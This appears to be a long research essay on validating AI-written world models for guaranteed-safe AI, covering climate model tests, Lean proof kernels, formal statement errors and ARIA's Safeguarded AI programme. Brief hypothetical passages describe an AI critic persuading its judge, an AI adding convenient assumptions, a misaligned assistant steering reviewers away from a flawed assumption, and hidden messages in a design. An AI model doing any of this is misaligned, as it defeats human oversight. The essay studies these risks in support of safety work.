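Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*, prematurely presents the higher estimate as proof that the discarded models were right. Gyuleva told reporters that the result needs confirmation from other evidence, and Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University, was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good test of models. These experts understand the physics, share the same data and have worked on the question for decades. If they can disagree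 about which models passed, people should not expect a quick verdict on a world model whose concepts are new to them.

### Reliability without insight

Some philosophers accept reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people can trust a process they don't understand if it has proved reliable. Learned weather models are a natural example.

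Juan Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, applies it to computer models under the name computational reliabilism. He does not require anyone to follow the calculation. He does require more than a high score, and lists three kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- **Technical performance**, such as error rates and tests of robustness.
- **Scientific practice**, including whether the program implements sound theories and concepts.
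- **Social scrutiny**, such as debate, replication and clinical trials.

Durán gives the example of a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. He denies that this score made the network reliable, because nobody had built in any theory of what makes someone a criminal. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) contrasts this way of judging reliability with attempts to justify results by revealing a program's inner workings.

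The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a program with an excellent record can make one error so bad that people should stop trusting it, even though its overall error rate has barely changed. This objection applies directly to certification. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after about 37 seconds because a number was too large for its navigation software to store. The software had worked well on the slower Ariane 4.

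Durán answers that such errors show some evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. A face-recognition program may be reliable only for people without masks, and its users should say so. If an error might be a random glitch, they can rerun the program, and if the error recurs, the fault is probably systematic. He notes that formal verification would have caught the mistake in the Ariane case.

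These are sensible repairs, but most begin after someone has noticed a serious error. In one of Durán's own cases, a drug-monitoring program wrongly flagged a woman for misusing prescription drugs because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. A check for pets is easy to add afterwards, but a model that certifies plans needs the relevant check before it approves a dangerous one.

His second kind of evidence also brings back the critics' problem. People have to understand the concepts a model of human biology implements before they can say whether those concepts are sound. If they relied on the record alone, they would have no answer to the example of the face-reading network.

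### A world model written and checked by AI

If an AI system wrote a model of how drugs affect the body and other AI systems checked it, some of the arrangements that make scientific results trustworthy would carry over more fully than others.

Many checkers would be available, but it is doubtful that they would be independent. As with ensembles of simulators, five checkers that share the same blind spots and always agree provide no more evidence than one. Using checkers from different companies may help, but they learn from much of the same text. The best equivalent of the LVD detector would be a separate source of evidence, such as new laboratory measurements that no AI system had produced or selected.

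People would understand some parts of an AI-built model better than others. They could probably recognise a wrong limit on ice crystals in an AI-written climate model, because the science already exists. In a new theory of disease, they might find a similar limit on some unfamiliar quantity and not know whether it was a mistake. They could ask an AI system, but then Hardwig's chain of trust would end with an AI system that had the evidence. People would be laymen who need grounds for trusting that system, and only other AI systems would be its peers.

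Of the methods scientists use, testing predictions that could fail carries over best to AI-built world models. The AI system could register exact forecasts before an experiment, and people could score them without understanding the model. Blinding would be harder than at CERN, because the scientific literature used to train an AI system contains the results of most past experiments. Similarly, a test against ice-age temperatures is much weaker if the model's builder knew those temperatures and could adjust the model to match. People would therefore need new data, which they could get only from experiments they were willing to run.

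Scientists also gain recognition by exposing each other's errors, especially in famous results, so physicists outside OPERA had a strong motive to look for its mistake. Developers can reward an AI critic for finding faults, but someone has to decide which reported faults are real, and the critic may learn to persuade that judge instead of finding real faults. A company that wants to sell the certified system also has a motive to end the search for faults early. Paying outside teams for each fault they find would help, at least for faults that an experiment can confirm.

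Time may be the hardest to replace. Physicists needed about nine months to settle the OPERA result. Climate scientists published the repair to CESM2's clouds about four years after the model's release, and Gyuleva and colleagues' satellite test needed 24 years of measurements. *Modern climate models are more accurate than ever* (University of Hamburg, 2026) describes a comparison of 176 climate models from the past 30 years, which found that their temperature maps had become much more accurate on average. AI could speed up the analysis and the search for errors in code, but it can't make a satellite record longer or show today what a drug does to people after 20 years. A developer who replaces the world model every few months would also keep restarting its track record. Keeping one version for years would solve that, but its owners would have to accept an older model while their competitors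 used newer ones.

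## Machine-checked mathematics and what it leaves for people to read

AI systems now write mathematical proofs far too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians can accept these proofs within weeks, without waiting for the systems to build a track record, because a small program checks every step. Mathematics is the clearest case in which people rightly rely on work they cannot follow, but they still have to read some of it.

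### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. AI companies have written their largest recent proofs in one called Lean. The process has four steps:

1. A person or an AI system states a theorem, using definitions from a library or new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often with tools that fill in routine steps.
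3. Lean translates the proof into a minimal language with a few fixed rules.
4. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks that every step obeys the rules and that the proof ends at the stated theorem.

*What is the kernel?* explains that, with this design, people don't have to trust the rest of the system. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject a false step whether it came from a student or from an AI system trying to cheat.

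People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement. The axioms are easy to check, because Lean has three standard ones and a command that lists every axiom a proof uses. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. Someone trustworthy should write the statement in a separate file, and a tool can then confirm that the AI system proved exactly that statement, with the same definitions. But the manual warns that Lean cannot establish whether the statement is the intended one.

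Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). A slightly outdated copy of nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

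Paulson argued in a 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, that independent checkers add little. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

Lean now ships with four additional kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it accepts no contradictions if standard set theory is consistent. That proof was possible because people can define exactly what a kernel should accept. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to help check it, as the kernel's supervisor recounts in *Riemann con leche*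 (Breitner, 2026).

### The longest proof in mathematics

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

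About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, though Scientific American reported in 2015 that some estimates were closer to 10,000 pages. Mathematicians mostly had to take each other's word for it, like the physicists in Hardwig's example. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the argument for one class, the quasithin groups, had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it about two decades later with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

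*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes a computer-checked version of the theorem that the company Axiom Math released in October 2026. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about four years.

The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, a claim in a 1986 proof by Walter fails for one particular group. Axiom worked with two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. The classification itself turned out to be right, but trust among experts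 had left a false step in its proof for 40 years.

People still have to read the statement of a machine-checked theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, reports that the crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines, roughly one in every 7,700 lines of the project. Even so, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thought the proof's existence was the best evidence that the statement was right.

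This evidence is good but one-sided. If the code defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, wrongly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false and have no valid proof. But if one definition were so loose that it matched every group, the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

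Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the theory in 1954, but for decades nobody could prove that its quantum version was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof for the pure theory, which leaves out quarks. It gave the proof to five outside experts, including David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. The experts withheld the proof while they reviewed it.

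The committee's November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether the proof established the announced theorem. The committee compared the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

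The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction depends.

A weak statement is a particular danger in theorems that prove something exists. If the list of required properties is too short, a much simpler object than the intended one may satisfy it. For example, a theory of particles that never interact can satisfy the usual general axioms for a quantum field theory, so satisfying those axioms is not enough to make something Yang–Mills theory.

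This review is an encouraging precedent. Within about a month of the announcement, five people found a gap between an AI system's claim and its formal theorem and closed it without having to check the proof line by line. But physicists had studied Yang–Mills theory for 70 years and knew which properties to require. Reviewers would have no comparable list of properties for a theory of disease that an AI system had just invented.

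### How often formal statements are wrong

A formal statement can look right and still be false. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a version in Lean that allows a, b and c to be any natural number. In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it has no valid proof.

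Researchers have measured how often such mistakes occur.

| Formal statements | Written by | Share with errors or mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorems of 50 recent research papers | Experts, with human review | 22% |
| miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly competition problems | People | More than half |
| miniF2F problems translated by Herald | AI | 34% |
| miniF2F problems translated by Kimina | AI | 11% |

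The research theorems come from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote the 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven other papers, the audits found that the theorem was false as published because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers could confirm each error once an AI system had pointed it out, and nobody has reported another since they released the corrected set.

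*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports the other figures. Many of the mismatches made a problem easier than the original, while 16 problems were impossible to prove as written. An AI judge had passed about 97% of Herald's translations, but people accepted only 66%. Newer translators are probably better, but a gap that large is a reason not to let AI judges make the final decision on whether a translation is faithful.

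AI reviewers can also raise many false alarms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels. The model caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, or about three false alarms for each real error. That rate is tolerable in mathematics, where an expert can often tell whether a warning is correct by trying a special case.

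Mistakes that make a statement too easy are especially dangerous because an AI system searching for a proof is likely to find them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how a system called Aristotle solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared. Planners find errors in learned simulators in much the same way.

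A written explanation can also differ from the code. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and released a paper and a version in Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the two do not match. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the code needs five and is proved differently. So although the code proves the theorem, it does not confirm the paper's argument.

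The same mismatch could mislead people who review a world model. They would naturally read the AI system's explanation, while the verifier would use the code. They could then approve a sensible explanation even though the code contains different assumptions.

### Why a world model is not like a proof

Almost all of Axiom's 43 million lines are proof, which the kernel can check, so nobody has to read them. A world model belongs with the definitions and axioms, which people do have to read. If an AI system wrote a 43-million-line model of human biology, the kernel could check that a drug's safety followed from the model, but any line of the model could contain a false assumption. In certification, AI would therefore write much of what people have to trust, as well as the proofs.

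Each factual claim in a world model acts as an extra axiom. Software can list these claims but can't determine from the list whether demand on a power grid changes by at most 30 megawatts in four seconds. An AI system that wrote the model could make its own plans provably safe by adding a convenient assumption.

Contradictory assumptions would be even worse, because anything follows from a contradiction, so the verifier could certify every plan. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem whose conditions were impossible to satisfy, which made it trivial to prove. People could look for this fault in a world model by asking an AI system to prove that a plainly dangerous plan is safe. A successful proof would expose the fault, but a failed attempt would not show that the model was consistent.

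A correct theorem about a good model can still be false about the world. Smithsonian Magazine points out that no real fluid can blow up as the Navier–Stokes equations can. People can still use those equations to design aircraft and build climate models because they know where the equations apply, from evidence that is in neither the proof nor the kernel. For example, the equations treat a fluid as continuous, which stops being accurate at the scale of molecules.

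### Deriving a world model from accepted physics

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can reply that much of a world model need not be assumed. At Level 4 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, an AI system would derive it from accepted physics, and a kernel could check the derivation. Much of the AI system's work would then be part of the proof again.

It can work well for a simple question. Suppose a power line gains at most 100 watts of heat per metre from all sources, and warming one metre of it by one degree takes 1,300 joules. Since energy is conserved, the temperature can rise in four seconds by at most

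100 × 4 / 1,300 ≈ 0.31 degrees

This holds even with no wind to cool the line, so an engineer can check the two numbers and accept the conclusion without a weather forecast.

Over an hour, however, the same reasoning allows a rise of 277 degrees, so the verifier could prove hardly any plan safe. A tighter limit has to include cooling by the wind, so the model needs a forecast or a guaranteed minimum wind speed. Deriving a precise limit therefore takes more work and more data than deriving a rough one.

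Starting from more fundamental laws requires even more computation, by a wide margin. A full quantum description of 300 particles, each with only two possible states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof would therefore need a simpler approximation with a proven limit on its error, as Ammann's virus screen would.

The mathematical foundations are also incomplete. Pure Yang–Mills theory does not include the quarks that make up protons and neutrons. The committee's wider task includes a result on quantum chromodynamics, which does include them, but on 25 November the committee released OpenAI's remaining material marked as unassessed. Grid engineers can avoid this problem by starting from the laws of heat and electricity, which have survived more than a century of testing, but they would then have to know where those laws stop being accurate.

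Even complete laws would not supply local facts, such as how many air conditioners are running, or define harm. The definitions behind the classification took thousands of lines in Lean, although mathematicians had already defined the groups exactly on paper. Doctors have no exact molecular definition of harm to a patient, and without one, a proof about the molecules could not establish that a drug is safe.

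## What the Safeguarded AI programme has tried and concluded

The main funded attempt to build certifying world models is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and ran it until 2026, when Nora Ammann took over. The programme has always relied on people to check the model, but its plan for how much of the world to model first has changed.

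### Checking a model of the world line by line

The programme grew out of Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture. Kolly and Segerie discussed the plan with him and explained it in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). Language models close to human level would review about two million scientific papers and turn the useful parts into one formal model, covering every scale from quantum chemistry upwards. Another AI system would train inside this model, and a proof would show that the system avoided a list of catastrophes. People would verify the model line by line.

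Nobody would have to understand the whole model. It would grow through small patches, each simple enough for one expert in the field to understand fully, and software would record who had approved each change. Suppose the model had 43 million lines, as many as Axiom's proof, and 10,000 experts each checked 100 lines a day. They would finish in 43 days, so a large enough project could check a model of that length. But separately approved patches can still conflict, and 10,000 patches form about 50 million pairs that could conflict.

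Kolly and Segerie acknowledged that the model might need a large part of all human knowledge, much of which nobody has put into computable form. They also worried that experts would be unable to read it. The plan was to write the model in terms of infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, had said that only three people fully understood the main series of articles on it. A toxicologist could therefore understand a poison thoroughly and still be unable to tell whether a patch described it correctly. Software could translate the patch into familiar terms, but the toxicologist would then have to trust the translation.

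In later comments on the article, a sceptical reviewer urged the programme to test its most doubtful assumptions early with small prototypes, and expected them to fail. One of the article's two authors still supported the plan but said the lack of prototypes was their main reason for not recommending such approaches more strongly to policymakers.

### Expert review in the first thesis

ARIA's first plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), called the mathematical models a "root of trust" that teams of people must audit, so the modelling language had to be readable by people as well as by proof checkers. AI copilots would help write the models under the supervision of domain experts and discuss changes with them, much as programmers review each other's code.

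This plan was much narrower than the Open Agency Architecture. Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists already broadly agreed on how the system worked and could measure it in enough detail. He wanted the difficulty to come mainly from the number of parts in the system. His candidates included power grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

These criteria favour domains where people already have the concepts needed to judge a model. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but even a complete success would have provided little evidence about whether reviewers could judge a model whose science was new to them.

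Dalrymple also wanted tools that would let experts edit models, try to break specifications and review sample trajectories, which are examples of how events could unfold in the model. ARIA suggested that AI assistants could help with this. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency planned to spend £14.2 million on these tools and their underlying platform, and to decide after 12 months whether to continue. Sample trajectories would help an engineer notice a simulated grid behaving absurdly, but not an error that made a dangerous plan look ordinary.

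### Why the programme changed course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning branch, which would have given £18 million to a single organisation. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected every applicant anyway. AI was improving faster than he had expected, and he thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. ARIA put the money into the mathematical toolkit instead. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

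His forecast has held up well for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The other reason was political. Dalrymple had hoped that a convincing demonstration would lead rival countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely agreement had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

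Neither of ARIA's reasons for the pivot concerns validation. ARIA does not cite any failed attempt to validate a world model, and there was little to validate because the programme had mostly funded theory. The pivot is not evidence for the critics' view, but it did postpone experiments that could have tested it.

### Where the trust ends up

Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then understand and audit carefully. Ammann thus accepts the critics' point that a proof leaves something for people to judge, but implies that it is much smaller than the original task.

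It can be very small for software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's call for cybersecurity proposals, gives the example of a program that controls access to a private network. The specification requires, roughly, that only authorised devices can find and reach the machines they are allowed to use, even as devices join, change keys and leave. A network engineer can judge that requirement without reading the program or its proof. But the proof assumes that whoever issues the identities does so correctly. If an impostor persuades the issuer to enrol a laptop, the program will let the laptop in even though the theorem still holds.

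ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a list of threats may omit real attacks, and that assumptions may fail in use. It addresses this by hiring an independent red team to try to break each system. In every eight-week cycle, developers build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the developers review the results in the last. The developers must also publish their specifications and proofs.

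HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is an encouraging precedent. It produced verified flight-control software for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break the software. Red teams are a good way to test assumptions about software because they can break into a test machine without harming anyone and everyone can see whether they succeeded, but nobody could safely test a model of a new virus this way.

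Ammann also lists scalable oversight among the tools the programme wants to build. She uses the term narrowly, to mean helping people follow research that moves orders of magnitude faster than they are used to. The tools would direct their attention to where it is most needed and show where each choice came from. Critics who read the term more broadly could take it as an admission that the original problem has come back.

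That would help with volume, but not necessarily with ideas that people can't understand. If AI agents make 10,000 modelling choices a day and reviewers can examine 100, the tool must pick the 1% that matter. People could test it by planting 50 known errors and counting how many reach the reviewers, though this would test it only on the kinds of error they had thought of.

If an AI system chooses the assumptions and decides which ones to show reviewers, its alignment also matters. A misaligned assistant could keep reviewers busy with trivial faults and never mention the assumption that makes its own plan look safe. Alignment matters much less for finding proofs, because the checker tests them anyway. Ammann says that the approach should not require anyone to trust AI blindly, but she leaves open how much help people can get from AI that is not well aligned.

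### Checking science for consistency

The second thesis still includes scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the climate and the economy. Ammann says mixed evidence and uncertain causes in these fields may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".

The difference can be large. In the simplest model of an epidemic, each infected person initially infects

R = b × D

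others, where b is the number infected per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. To stop the spread, a fully effective vaccine must reach a share of the population equal to

1 − 1/R

Suppose b is 0.3. If one part of the model sets D to 5 days and another sets it to 8, a consistency check will find the conflict. If every part sets D to 5 but the true value is 8, the model passes the check. It then gives an R of 1.5 and a vaccination target of 33% of people, when the real R is 2.4 and the target should be 58%.

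Consistency checks are still worth having, especially when different teams write different parts of a model. They can't replace validation, and Ammann doesn't suggest they could. She says the aim in these fields is to make models easier to audit and more useful for decisions, not to certify AI systems that act on their own.

### What the projects have tested

Nine teams began work on applications in the first phase, two of them led from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Under the first thesis, application teams were to find out what users needed and draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's own tools were ready.

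One of them, SAILS, studied the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems. This useful groundwork suggests that practitioners can help describe a complicated system formally, but it doesn't show whether they would notice errors in a model that an AI system had written.

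The theory teams are working on a language that people, and later AI systems, can use to write world models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, which lists 22 theory projects, the goal is to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. A good language would make assumptions easier to state and combine, but people would still have to find out whether those assumptions were true.

ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals restricts them to "pure cyber", meaning attacks made entirely by sending data to a machine. ARIA argues that people can in principle describe every route for such an attack. It excludes misconfigured systems, physical leaks of information, compromised suppliers and attackers who deceive employees. ARIA also cites an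 estimate that pure cyber accounts for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage involves things that a model of the software would omit.

The programme has therefore turned to the models that people are best placed to validate. It has not yet reported a test in which experts audited an AI-written model of a power grid, and a model of human biology would be much harder to audit. Even for software, Ammann writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system at scale "remains genuinely hard". She hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

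### World models that answer questions

In July 2026, after stepping down as director to become a technical adviser to the programme, Dalrymple discussed the critics' objection in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, said that relying on a world model seemed to move his uncertainty from one place to another, and that he had never understood how he could become confident enough in the model.

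Dalrymple replied that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. A simulator starts from one state of the world and computes what happens next. He wants a set of scientific assumptions from which an AI system can prove answers to particular questions, such as whether the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. The proof wouldn't have to predict where any hurricane goes.

He expects people to be able to check the assumptions because good scientific theories tend to be short. A computer chip has billions of components, but the physics behind it fits into far fewer equations. Proofs about complicated designs may be too hard for anyone to understand, he said, but they would rest on assumptions that are "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists could audit these assumptions with help from AI.

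This is a good argument about scientific laws, and it directly challenges the premise that a rich enough model must be a superhuman product. It is weaker for the facts a model needs in addition to those laws. The grid engineers of 1996 knew the physics of electricity but left the controls at several dams out of their model, and a better theory would not have reduced the number of dams they had to include.

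Dalrymple would also allow neural networks inside a proof, provided that the proof limits their errors. A network might propose a solution to an equation, for example, and a checker could measure how far the solution violates the equation. How much this guarantees depends on the system. Suppose a quantity x should follow

dx/dt = a × x

and the network's solution starts at the right value but violates the equation by up to 0.001 at every moment. If a is −1, disturbances die away, and after 10 units of time the solution is off by at most 0.001. If a is +1, disturbances grow, and it can be off by 22. The method therefore suits a power line that settles to a steady temperature much better than it suits the weather.

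He limits his claim to uses where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. For example, he would have AI design a factory and prove that it makes only protective masks, rather than try to verify that a particular genetic sequence is harmless, as Ammann's virus screen would. To stop an AI system from hiding a message in the design of a mask, people would add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one design was best. He estimates that tasks with unique answers of this kind generate 5% to 12% of GDP. If he is right, that part of the economy could avoid the hardest validation problems, but most of the economy could not.

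The tools for this don't exist yet. Dalrymple said the work on world models had so far been almost entirely theoretical and that he expected usable tools at the end of 2027. They would need to be ready already to serve his original purpose, which was to contain dangerous superintelligence.

He now expects many of the users to be aligned AI systems, which would prove things to each other and form a coalition against rogue ones. His confidence that such systems will exist comes largely from his own conversations with recent models, and he admits he can't pass this evidence on to others. The coalition would depend on AI systems that people already had reason to trust, whereas the original plan was to get useful work out of untrusted systems.
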